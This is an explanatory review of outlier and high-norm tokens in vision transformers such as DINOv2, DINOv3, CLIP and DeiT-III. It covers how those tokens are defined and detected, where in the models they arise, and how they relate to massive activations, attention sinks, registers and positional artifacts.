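# Outlier Tokens and High-Norm Artifacts in Vision Transformers

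## How a vision transformer represents an image

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and represents each patch by a vector, a list of roughly a thousand numbers. Other programs use these vectors to label the image, outline the objects in it or estimate how far away they are. In many large vision transformers, a few vectors, mostly those for patches of plain background, have a norm (the overall size of a vector's numbers) several times larger than the rest. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found this in a test model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When they mapped the norms of the patch vectors, the largest were in the sky and other areas with little detail.

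Some vision transformers produce a few patch vectors that are much longer than the rest, which researchers call outlier tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues gave the first systematic account of them in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had lengths between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150, which is about six in an image of 256 patches. In *SINDER* (2024), Wang, Zhang and Salzmann measured average lengths over 500 photographs of 434.0 for the long vectors and 57.6 for the others. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that outlier tokens still appear in image-text training on industry-scale data. Explaining them requires some knowledge of how an image passes through the network.

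### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the design that nearly all later models follow. Cutting a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a single learned matrix $E$ maps to a vector of $D$ numbers called the patch token. $D$ stays the same throughout the network. It is 768 in the "Base" size, 1,024 in "Large" and 1,280 in "Huge". The biggest DINOv2 model uses 1,536.

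A patch token does not yet contain its patch's position in the image, so the network adds a learned position vector to each token. After training, nearby patches tend to have similar position vectors. Some newer models, such as DINOv3, instead encode relative position in the attention step described below. The network also puts an extra learned vector, the CLS token, at the start of the sequence. This token does not correspond to any patch, and its final state represents the whole image.

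The sequence then runs through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model and 40 in the biggest DINOv2. Each layer has two blocks. Multi-head self-attention (MSA) moves information between tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one non-linear step in the middle, then processes every token separately. With $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the raw patches and LN for layer normalisation, the whole computation is

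$$z_0 = [x_{\text{cls}};\; x_1E;\; \dots;\; x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

The plus sign at the end of each of the last two lines means that a block adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. At any depth, the vector is the starting vector plus the output of every block so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one block adds stays there unless a later block subtracts it. So if a patch of sky ends up with a vector of length 434, some block, or several blocks adding in the same direction, must have added a very long vector at that position. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that the jump in length occurs right after MLP blocks.

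### Attention

Inside an attention block, each token produces three shorter vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists, and $o_i$ is what token $i$ receives. A block runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results. The formula on the left is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes each querying token's weights add up to 1. A token therefore has to distribute its full unit of attention even if no other token holds anything relevant to it. A token that collects a large share of attention regardless of the query is called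 an attention sink.

### Length, direction and layer normalisation

The length of a token here means its L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length in $D$ dimensions:

$$\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_D^2}$$

Before each block reads a token, layer normalisation rescales it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, defined the operation with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the vector's own coordinates, plus a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$ for each coordinate:

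$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Multiplying $x$ by any positive number scales both $x - \mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor, which cancels, so a token ten times as long, pointing the same way, gives the same result. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that the operation removes the part of the vector that is equal in all coordinates and rescales the rest to the fixed length $\sqrt{D}$, which is about 39 for the largest DINOv2 model. Many newer networks use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that RMSNorm also moves every vector onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{D}$ before applying the gain.

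Normalisation thus removes a token's length from the next block's input but preserves its direction, so if later blocks treat an outlier differently from its neighbours, they can only be responding to its direction. The final normalisation also removes most of the difference in length, so Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, measured norms just before it, as Darcet and colleagues had done earlier.

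The length still matters to the network because the residual stream keeps the vector at full size, and an update of ordinary size can hardly change the direction of a very long token. Suppose a block adds an update of length 10 at right angles to a token. Using the averages from *SINDER*, the update turns an ordinary token of length 57.6 by about 10 degrees and an outlier of length 434 by little more than 1 degree.

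### How researchers read the features

Most users of these models leave the trained network frozen and work with its output vectors. The standard test of these vectors is the linear probe, a linear model trained on them for one task and scored on its accuracy. A linear model can do little computation of its own, so a high score means that the information was already in the vectors in an easily readable form. Siméoni and colleagues, for example, train one linear classifier on the CLS token to name the main object in an image, and one linear layer on the patch tokens to mark which object each part of an image belongs to. A probe doesn't show whether the network itself uses the information, and this limit matters for outlier tokens.

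Marking regions in this way is a form of dense prediction, which covers any task that needs an answer for every point of the image. In semantic segmentation, the answer is a category such as road or tree. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. In depth estimation, the answer is a distance from the camera. Both tasks need patch tokens that still describe their own patches, whereas a classifier that reads only the CLS token can do well even when the patch tokens are partly useless. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) say in *Denoising Vision Transformers* that faults in feature maps went unnoticed for so long because classification accuracy does not reveal them.

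Classification and segmentation quality can move in opposite directions. While training DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues saw classification improve throughout, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. The patch norms stayed stable, so the decline had a cause other than outlier tokens.

Attention maps are another way to examine a vision transformer. They usually show the weights that the CLS token gives to each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their model attended to regions relevant to the classification, but an attention map is not a reliable explanation of what the network based its answer on. Some maps have bright spots on empty background, and even a clean map shows only part of what each patch contributes to the CLS token. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and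 Steinhardt (2023) write this contribution as the attention weight multiplied by a transformed version of the patch's vector. A patch with a large weight therefore contributes very little if its transformed vector is short.

An attention map also differs from a map of norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues show that in DINOv2-Large a patch can dominate the attention map without having an unusually high norm. They attribute the confusion between the two to an early focus on the largest DINOv2 model, where both maps look nearly the same.

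### The models

The same few families of models appear throughout the research. They differ more in their training task than in their architecture. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the core design as largely unchanged since 2020 and counts SigLIP 2 among the recent systems that keep it.

- DINO (2021) learns without labels. A student network has to match the output of a teacher network on a different view of the same image, and the teacher is itself a slowly updated copy of the student.
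- DINOv2 (2023) keeps this task and adds a local one, in which the student predicts the content of patches hidden from it.
- DINOv3 (2025) scales the same recipe up to 6.7 billion parameters and adds a late phase that holds the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier state of the model.
- CLIP (2021) learns from images with captions, by making the vector of each image similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch. OpenCLIP is an open-source reproduction.
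- SigLIP 2 (2025) also matches images with text, on more than 40 billion pairs. The SigLIP line scores each pairing separately as a match or a mismatch.
- DeiT-III (2022) learns from labelled photographs to predict the label.

Darcet and colleagues found outlier tokens in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III but none in the original DINO. To remove them, they added register tokens, which are extra learned input vectors that do not correspond to any image patch. The network discards these tokens at the output.

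### Structure or noise

Darcet and colleagues suggested that large models recognise patches with little information of their own and reuse those tokens to store and process information about the whole image. On that view, outlier tokens are part of how the network works. Other researchers describe them as defects or as noise to remove. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Yang and colleagues use "noise" and "artifact" interchangeably, while Baxevanakis and colleagues use "visual noise" for scattered tokens with moderately high norms and "artifact" for clear-cut spots. The rest of the disagreement involves three separate claims: that the outliers are random, that they are unrelated to the input image, and that they harm later uses of the features.

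The outlier tokens of an image point in nearly the same direction. In *SINDER*, Wang and colleagues measured an average angle of 3.1 degrees between the outlier tokens of one image, compared with 72.8 degrees for all patch tokens. Random vectors in 1,536 dimensions would be close to perpendicular.

It is much harder to settle whether outlier tokens are unrelated to the input. The same study found that the average outliers of two different images were only 5.5 degrees apart, and concluded that these tokens carry essentially no information about the input, local or global. Yet when Darcet and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify aircraft types from a single token, it was right 79.1% of the time with an outlier and 17.1% with an ordinary patch token. Both results come from the largest DINOv2 model. They are less contradictory than they seem, because two vectors of length 434 that are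 5.5 degrees apart still differ by about 42 units, not much less than the full length of an ordinary token. A probe can ignore the large part that all outliers share and use the differences that remain.

Researchers still dispute what that rest contains. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) sums up the earlier work as showing a "structural behavior" of large models, in which tokens hold information about the whole image in place of local detail. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) proposes instead that outliers carry texture and background. It bases this on captions that a second AI model wrote for those patches, which is fairly indirect evidence.

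A token can be useful inside the network and still cause problems for a program that uses it as a description of a patch of sky. Darcet and colleagues called the behaviour "not bad in itself" and objected only to it happening in the patch tokens. The damage varies a lot. In their DINOv2 experiments, training with registers raised the score of a method that finds objects without labels from 35.3 to 55.4 on one standard set of photographs, but raised segmentation only from 46.6 to 47.9 mIoU. In the 7-billion-parameter test model for DINOv3, registers removed the long vectors from the sky, but segmentation fell from 53.2 to 53.0.

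## What counts as an outlier token

Whether a patch token is an outlier depends on how far its norm lies above those of the other patch tokens in the same model and at the same layer. With $z_{\ell,t}$ for the vector of patch $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $\tau$ for a threshold, the outliers are the set

$$O_\ell = \{\, t : \lVert z_{\ell,t} \rVert_2 > \tau \,\}$$

*Beyond Semantics* defines outlier tokens in CLIP with a mask that is 1 for every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 for the rest. The CLS token and any register tokens don't count as outliers, whatever their norm. The definition doesn't specify $\tau$, and researchers have chosen it in ways that can select quite different tokens. Some researchers ignore the norm and look for an unusual direction or a single large coordinate.

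### Cutoffs on the norm

The distribution of token norms in the largest DINOv2 model has two separate peaks, so in 2023 Darcet and colleagues could pick their cutoff of 150 by hand. Few tokens have norms between the peaks, so a somewhat different cutoff would have selected nearly the same tokens.

This cutoff does not carry over to other models, as Darcet and colleagues warned. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* uses 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2-Large. In DeiT-III-Small, Baxevanakis and colleagues measured most norms between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would flag almost every token. The same problem occurs in language models, where *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found that a common cutoff of 100 for single coordinates fails in smaller models. The largest values in these models stay well below 100 but otherwise behave like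 those in large models.

DeiT-III-Small also has no gap in which to place a cutoff. Its norms form one hump with a long tail from 900 to 1,400, so any cutoff along the tail is arbitrary. OpenCLIP-Base has two distinct clusters that a cutoff can separate, and DINOv2-Base has a single narrow, symmetric hump.

To apply the same rule to many models, Baxevanakis and colleagues collected token norms over 5,000 images and set the cutoff at the 98th percentile of each model's own distribution. This adapts to the scale of the model, but it labels 2% of the tokens as outliers whatever the distribution looks like. The error is small in the largest DINOv2 model. If 2.37% of its tokens are outliers, as Darcet and colleagues measured, the percentile rule labels about one in six outliers as normal, and these make up only 0.4% of the normal group.

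The error matters more in DINOv2-Small. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no outliers in its norm maps and included it as a contrast, but the percentile rule still labeled some of its tokens as outliers. A linear probe identified the correct grid position for 19.18% of those tokens and 28.05% of the others. High-norm tokens can therefore differ from lower-norm ones even in a model that has no separate class of outliers, so such a difference isn't evidence that the class exists. The gap was much wider in the largest DINOv2 model, at 7.60% against 45.48%. When the probe had to name the image's category, the two groups differed by less than 2 percentage points in DINOv2-Small and by 18 in the largest model.

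*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* has a more serious version of this problem. It treated the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms at layer 8 of DINOv2-Small as outliers, but Darcet and colleagues had measured that share in the largest model. Neither they nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in the small one. The texture and background content that the paper attributes to outliers may therefore belong to ordinary tokens with the highest norms. The paper's own intervention is consistent with this. Erasing the five most active features learned from the supposed outliers changed the network's representation by 0.31%, compared with 0.65% for features learned from all tokens.

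One contrary report, *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025), states that DINOv2-Small also repurposes patch tokens. Part of the disagreement may come from which vector is measured. In the last attention block of DINOv2-Small, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw some tokens whose keys had unusually large norms, but most of these tokens had ordinary norms at the output.

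Repeating a test at several cutoffs is an easy way to check any percentile rule. Baxevanakis and colleagues did this for one version of PVT-v2, a vision transformer that merges its tokens into a coarser grid in stages. As they narrowed the group from the top 50% of tokens by norm to the top 2%, the probe's accuracy on position kept rising. In that model, position information increases gradually with the norm, so no single cutoff is special for this property.

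### Direction and single coordinates

Wang and colleagues used direction instead of length in their 2024 repair method, SINDER. For each layer they computed the singular defect direction $\nu$, which depends only on the model's weights, and scored every patch token by how closely it lines up with $\nu$:

$$s_t = \left| \frac{x_t}{\lVert x_t \rVert} \cdot \nu \right|$$

The score is 1 for a token parallel to $\nu$ and 0 for one at right angles to it. A token is flagged if its score is more than four standard deviations from the mean over the image, and an image counts as clear if every layer has fewer than three flagged tokens. The score divides out the token's norm, so the same rule works at any scale.

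The rule has a ceiling that follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a share $p$ of the tokens has one high score and all the others share one low score. The high ones then lie

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 4 only if $p$ is below 1/17, or about 5.9%. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result on how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean, gives the same ceiling for every other pattern of scores. Outliers raise the standard deviation against which the rule measures them, so an image with very many of them can appear to have none. At a share of 2.37% the margin is comfortable, because the outliers can stand up to 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

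Even if all tokens pointed in random directions, the test would falsely flag about 0.13% of them as outliers. SINDER's training images have 1,369 patches each, so this would be roughly two tokens per image, which the definition of a clear image allows.

*Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) detects outlier tokens by checking a single coordinate. For each model, the method finds the layer with the highest ratio of largest to median token change. It then takes the ten tokens with the highest norms after that layer and identifies a coordinate where their values concentrate. This is coordinate 650 in CLIP-Large and 849 in the image encoder of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Once the coordinate is known, the method flags any token whose absolute value there exceeds 50. This takes one comparison per token, but it would miss an outlier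 whose high norm came from other coordinates.

### Where the rules disagree

Four invented models show how much the rules can disagree. Each image has 1,000 patches, and all images from one model have the same distribution of norms. In models A, B and C, ordinary tokens have norms spread evenly between 40 and 60 and a score of 0.1 against the singular defect direction, while outliers have norms between 400 and 450 and a score of 0.9. Model D is a copy of model A with every vector five times as long.

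| Invented model | True outliers | Norm above 150 | Top 2% by norm | Direction, over 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: some outliers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| B: many outliers | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| C: no outliers | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| D: model A, five times as long | 40 | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |

No rule gives the right answer in every row. The fixed cutoff fails in D, where ordinary tokens have norms of at least 200. The direction rule fails in B, where the mean score is 0.164 and the standard deviation is 0.217. A token there would need a score of 1.03 to count as an outlier, but scores cannot exceed 1.

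The percentile rule is wrong in every case. In C, it selects 20 tokens with norms between 59.6 and 60, where the average norm is 50. A study that compared these tokens with the other 980 could report the properties of "outliers" even though C has none. A histogram of the norms would reveal the mistake immediately, so it should come before any percentile.

### Long tokens, large coordinates and bright spots

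Outlier tokens are easy to confuse with massive activations and channel outliers. A layer's vectors can be arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. An outlier token is a row with a large norm. A massive activation is a single entry, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines as larger than 100 in magnitude and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. A channel outlier is a column with large values in most or all rows.

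A token with 1,024 coordinates, each of size 2, has a norm of 64. Raising one coordinate to 150 brings the norm to about 163, which exceeds the DINOv2 cutoff. That coordinate is only 75 times the size of the others, far too low a ratio to count as a massive activation. A token can also have a high norm without any dominant coordinate, since 1,024 values of size 14 give a norm of 448. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce an outlier token, and whether a given model produces its outlier tokens that way has to be measured.

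If every token has 150 in the same coordinate, all the norms are about 163 and no token stands out from its neighbours, but the fixed cutoff would still flag all of them. The shared coordinate also makes nearly all patches in the image look alike, because two tokens whose other coordinates are at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.85.

The 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model has channel outliers of this kind. Its registers kept the patch norms stable, but during training a few coordinates grew very large across all patches and images, which a map of patch norms would not reveal. These coordinates increase with depth and peak at the output layer. Penalising them during training lowered the model's performance, whereas deleting them from the finished model changed little. Its developers concluded that they carry mostly trivial information. The model's final layer normalisation shrinks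 them, so the developers recommend applying it before using the output. For features from earlier layers, they recommend batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate separately, or principal component analysis.

Sun and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in language models, between massive activations and coordinates that are large across many tokens. They found 10 such coordinates in one LLaMA 2 model and 25 in another, and massive activations occurred in none of them.

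Whether a single large entry makes a token an outlier depends on what the researcher compares it with. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) applied two existing criteria to 25 vision-language models, in which a language model processes image tokens along with text. Both criteria use the token's largest value among the coordinates where the language model is known to develop massive activations. The first divides this value by the root mean square of the token's own coordinates and requires a ratio of at least 20. In 21 of the models, it flagged between 83% and 100% of all image tokens. The second divides the value by the median size of all entries in the layer and requires a ratio of at least 1,000, and the value itself must have a size of at least 100. It flagged at most 1%.

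The looser criterion, a ratio of 20, is weaker than it may seem. In a token with $D$ coordinates, a ratio of $r$ means that one coordinate holds a share $r^2/D$ of the squared length. With 4,096 coordinates, a ratio of 20 is only about a tenth of the squared length. The stricter criterion falls in a natural gap, as the cutoff of 150 does in DINOv2. On unaltered images, fifteen models never exceeded 877, while each of the other ten reached at least 5,278.

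Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but each can occur without the other, so sinks need a separate test. Ngnawé and colleagues count an image token as a sink if it gets at least 30% of the attention that the text gives to the image in some deep layer. In nine of the ten models with massive activations on image tokens, a sink formed in about 97% of the runs that had such an activation. In the tenth, Molmo2-8B, a sink formed in only 24% to 34% of those runs. Some of the fifteen models without massive activations still had sinks.

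An attention artifact is even weaker evidence, because the attention map usually shows only the CLS token's attention. A researcher has to check that other tokens also attend to a bright spot in the map before calling it a sink.

Darcet and colleagues treated "high-norm" and "outlier" as synonyms and described artifacts as high-norm outlier tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues objected that artifacts in attention maps need not have high norms, whereas those in feature maps always do. Their claim about feature maps is true by definition, because they use the term to mean a map of norms. Wang and colleagues instead visualise features by turning the vectors' three main components into colours, so a spot in their images can reflect a vector's direction as well as its length.

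### The case of DINOv2-Large

The objection's main example is DINOv2-Large, for which Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the last layer's attention map with the output norms. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes the same model differently, reporting that outliers appear at the MLP of layer 17, counting from 0, and that attention sinks follow soon after. It also reports that the highest patch norm drops in the last layer, layer 23, which makes outliers hard to tell from other patches there, so the study identified them after layer 22.

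This difference matters because the attention weights of layer 23 are computed from the output of layer 22, while the norm map shows the output of layer 23. A token can therefore enter the last layer as an outlier, receive high attention from the CLS token and leave with a much smaller norm. The two maps would then disagree even if every attention artifact came from an outlier.

Three findings support this explanation. The highest norm, averaged over 1,000 images, is large after layer 22 and smaller after layer 23, as the explanation requires. Baxevanakis and colleagues also report that certain tokens in DINOv2-Large have unusually long keys in the last block, and those keys come from the vectors that enter it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that moving the activations of 45 MLP neurons to a randomly chosen patch also moved the high norm and the last layer's CLS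 attention to that patch. This third finding is the strongest because it shows that the same neurons control both.

The explanation is incomplete, though. In an appendix, Baxevanakis and colleagues note that a very small number of high-norm tokens remain in the final output of DINOv2-Large and are enough to spoil the norm map, so the last layer evidently does not shrink every outlier equally. Their maps for each block also get worse after the middle of the network, improve for a few blocks and then get worse again, which a single drop in the last layer would not produce. Neither group reports the norms after layer 22 for the patches that dominate the published attention maps.

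The choice of layer probably explains most of the disagreement. A norm map of the same images taken one layer earlier would test this. Until someone publishes one, DINOv2-Large is a poor example of attention artifacts without high norms. The vision-language models that form sinks without massive activations are better evidence that strong attention can occur without extreme values, although a massive activation is not the same as a high norm.

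Darcet and colleagues found outliers at the output of a Large model and the two larger sizes. But for their register experiments, they trained their own Large model on ImageNet-22k, a public collection of labelled photographs. Both later studies used versions trained on LVD-142M, Meta's private set of 142 million images. Different training data could change how strongly the last layer shrinks its outliers, so the 2023 result does not establish what happens in the last layer of the released model.

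## Which models, layers and image regions have outlier tokens

### Model size and training method

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues compared the output norms of DINOv2 models and found outlier tokens in the Large, Huge and giant sizes, but not in Tiny, Small or Base. They found none in the original DINO and concluded that it was the exception among vision transformers.

The plot comparing DINO with DINOv2 uses a Base-size DINO and a giant DINOv2, so the models differ in size as well as training. DINOv2 has no outliers at Base size either, so the plot doesn't show that the newer training method introduced them. DINO does differ from OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, which had outliers at Base size in the same study.

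Baxevanakis and colleagues later tested the claim that outliers come with large models, meaning those with more than 300 million parameters. They found high-norm tokens in the smaller OpenCLIP-Base and DeiT-III-Small, but none in DINOv2-Small or DINOv2-Base. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, had already reported high-norm tokens in DeiT-III-Small and found that registers only partly removed them. Size therefore predicts outliers within the DINOv2 family but not across families. Darcet and colleagues had already thought that training method and length played a part along with model size, but could not say which aspects of training were responsible.

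OpenCLIP-Base is a better counterexample than DeiT-III-Small because its norms form two separate clusters, while those of DeiT-III-Small only have a long tail. Baxevanakis and colleagues also report that norms are much higher in OpenCLIP-Base than in the larger OpenCLIP-Huge, and infer that the smaller model is more affected. This is weak evidence, since norms in different models are on different scales.

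Architecture matters too, because the training task alone is evidently not enough to produce outliers. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared vision transformers with ResNets, an older type of network that builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. They found high norms in a label-trained vision transformer and in OpenCLIP, but not in DINO or in any of the three ResNets, which were trained in the same three ways.

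In the table below, "output" means the patch tokens after the last layer but before the final layer normalisation.

| Model | Outlier tokens | Rule | Layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-Base | No | Norm histogram | Output | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINOv2 Tiny, Small, Base | No | Norm histogram | Output | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINOv2 Large, Huge, giant | Yes | Norm histogram | Output | Darcet and colleagues |
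| DINOv2-Large, released version | Yes | Norm above 150 | After layer 22 of 0–23 | *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* |
| DINOv3 test model, 7 billion parameters | Yes | Norm map and sorted norms | Output | Siméoni and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP-Base | Yes | Two clusters in the norm histogram | Output | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DeiT-III-Small | Long tail, no gap | Norm histogram | Output | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
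| PVT-v2, smallest version | No | Norm histogram | Output | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| PVT-v2, larger versions | Yes | Two peaks in the norm histogram | Output | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| Swin-v2 | Yes, in clusters | Norm map | Output | Baxevanakis and colleagues |

### Hierarchical models

The last three rows concern hierarchical vision transformers, which merge their tokens in stages. Swin also restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring tokens and shifts the windows between layers. Neither PVT-v2 nor Swin has a CLS token, and both average their final patch tokens to represent the whole image. A network can therefore form high-norm tokens without a CLS token.

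All the hierarchical models that Baxevanakis and colleagues mapped have fewer than 90 million parameters. The distribution of token norms in PVT-v2 has two peaks in every version except the smallest. The version they studied most closely has only 25.4 million parameters, and its high-norm tokens are confined to a few areas, much as in ordinary vision transformers.

Swin's high-norm tokens cover connected regions that belong together in the image, such as parts of one object, rather than isolated spots. Their norms make them outliers, but their positions could reflect the image's content.

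### Depth and training time

Outliers emerge partway through the network. In the giant DINOv2, they separate from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* recorded the highest patch norm after every block in two other models. The norm jumps at the MLP of layer 7 of 12 in OpenCLIP-Base and layer 18 of 24 in DINOv2-Large. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found in 50 images that the tokens with massive activations in CLIP-Large grow mainly in layers 11 and 12, about halfway through the network.

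Outlier tokens therefore first appear between 38% and 75% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Both extremes are DINOv2 models, so a researcher cannot work out the layer from the depth of the network alone. The layer numbers themselves are fairly close, at about 15 and 18. Part of the remaining gap may come from different methods, because Darcet and colleagues looked at when the whole distribution of norms splits, while the later study tracked only the highest norm.

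Training time also matters. The giant DINOv2 had no outliers during the first third of its training. The 7-billion-parameter test model for DINOv3 had them by 150,000 steps, when Siméoni and colleagues examined it. Neither result shows how long a smaller model would need to train before developing outliers. If outliers depend on size and training time together, some of the models without them might develop them with longer training.

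Another problem with background patches appears much earlier in training. Shi and colleagues identified the patch token with the highest cosine similarity to the CLS token in each image, then checked whether it lay inside the labelled box around the main object. In a Base-size vision transformer, it was inside the box in about 42% of images early in training and 44% at the end, even as classification accuracy rose steadily. The percentage was higher for a ResNet throughout training.

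This background bias and outlier tokens can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. DINO has no high norms but scores only 45.3%, compared with 71.1% for a ResNet trained the same way. Adding registers to the label-trained vision transformer removed its high norms, but its score fell from 42.7% to 41.5%. The difference in timing is less certain because the early bias and the late outliers were observed in different models. Measuring both during a single training run would settle it.

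### Plain regions

Outlier tokens tend to form where a patch looks like its surroundings. Darcet and colleagues tested this by comparing the two ends of the network. At the input, they took the patch embedding $e_t$, which is the vector that the matrix $E$ produces from the pixels of patch $t$. They then computed its cosine similarity to the embedding of each of its four neighbours $n$:

$$c_{t,n} = \frac{e_t \cdot e_n}{\lVert e_t \rVert \, \lVert e_n \rVert}$$

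A similarity near 1 means that a patch adds little to what its neighbour already provides. Patches whose output tokens had a norm above 150 were labelled outliers, and these were much more similar to their neighbours than the other patches were. The similarity was computed before attention had mixed the tokens, so the outliers cannot have caused it.

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test with their 98th-percentile cutoff. In the largest DINOv2 model, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as other patches to lie in areas with little information. DeiT-III-Medium and OpenCLIP-Base showed the same pattern.

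In DINOv2-Small the pattern was reversed, with the highest-norm tokens on patches that differed more from their neighbours. The model is a useful control because its top 2% of tokens by norm are not a separate class of outliers. Its result shows that selecting the highest-norm tokens does not always pick out plain patches.

Plainness is still far from sufficient. If 2% of all patches are outliers and these are 2.5 times as likely to lie in a plain area, the share of plain patches that become outliers is

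$$\frac{0.02 \times 2.5}{0.02 \times 2.5 + 0.98} \approx 0.049$$

About 95% of the plain patches therefore keep an ordinary norm, so something else must determine which ones become outliers. Outliers don't have to be in plain patches either. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* shows that editing neurons can move outliers to random patches, or even arrange them in the shape of a heart.

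The test gave weaker results for the hierarchical models. In Swin-Small, high-norm patches were only slightly more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. In PVT-v2, similarities were close to zero for both groups. Baxevanakis and colleagues concluded that the link between norm and redundancy depends on the architecture.

The PVT-v2 result may reflect the test more than the model. PVT-v2 places its first patches 4 pixels apart and then halves the grid three times, so a 224 by 224 pixel image starts as 56 by 56 tokens and ends as 7 by 7. Each output token covers 64 of the first patches, so it has no single matching patch embedding. Neighbouring patches also share pixels, so if their cosine similarity is near zero, cosine similarity is probably a poor measure of redundancy in this model.

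### Borders and stripes

Darcet and colleagues also mapped how often each position in the grid held an outlier. Outliers were more common near the border than in the centre, and at some positions more than 20% of the tokens were outliers, compared with 2.37% overall. They attribute this to people usually centring the subject of a photograph, which leaves plain background at the edges.

This fits the redundancy test, but a map of positions can't separate the effect of the border from the effect of the background. Photographs with the subject at the edge and plain background in the middle could separate them. If the background explains where outliers appear, the outliers in those images should be closer to the centre.

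The map for Meta's official version of DINOv2 also had vertical stripes, which came from how the training code resized the model's position vectors. DINOv2 learns a 16 by 16 grid of these vectors, and the code shrank it to 7 by 7 for smaller inputs. It used bicubic interpolation, which computes each new value from the four nearest old values along each axis. The code did not apply antialiasing, a smoothing step that makes all the old values contribute more evenly.

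The old columns therefore contribute very unequally. The centres of the 7 new columns lie about 2.3 old columns apart, so some old columns fall almost exactly on a centre and others fall between two. In PyTorch's standard bicubic formula, the fourth old column has a total weight of about 0.99 and the fifth about −0.15. Training corrects the position vectors through these same weights, so a correction shared by all the new columns reaches the fourth old column almost in full, while the fifth gets a small correction in the opposite direction.

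Darcet and colleagues checked this by sending equal corrections back through the resizing step, which produced similar stripes. When they trained models with antialiasing, the stripes disappeared from the map of outliers. This is good evidence that the resizing step causes the stripes. It is still odd that the stripes are only vertical, because the rows go through the same calculation as the columns, which should produce a grid.

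The stripes show that the location of an outlier depends on the position vectors as well as the image. It is still unknown how a poorly trained position vector makes an outlier more likely.

### Artifacts tied to a position

Position vectors also leave a pattern of their own in the features, one that stays in place when the image changes. In 2024, Yang and colleagues described the output of a vision transformer as a sum of three terms:

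$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{\text{pos}}) + h(x, E_{\text{pos}})$$

Here $f$ is the content of the image $x$, $g$ is an artifact that depends only on position, and $h$ is a remainder that depends on both. A single output isn't enough to separate these terms, so the method uses 768 random crops of each image, some of them flipped. A dog's ear appears at a different place in each crop, so $f$ should move with the ear while $g$ stays at the same place in the frame.

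During fitting, a small network learns $f$ as a function of location in the original image, and a single learned grid of vectors, shared by all crops, represents $g$. Halfway through, the method freezes this grid and adds a third component for $h$, with a penalty that keeps it small. Fitting one image takes 100 to 160 seconds.

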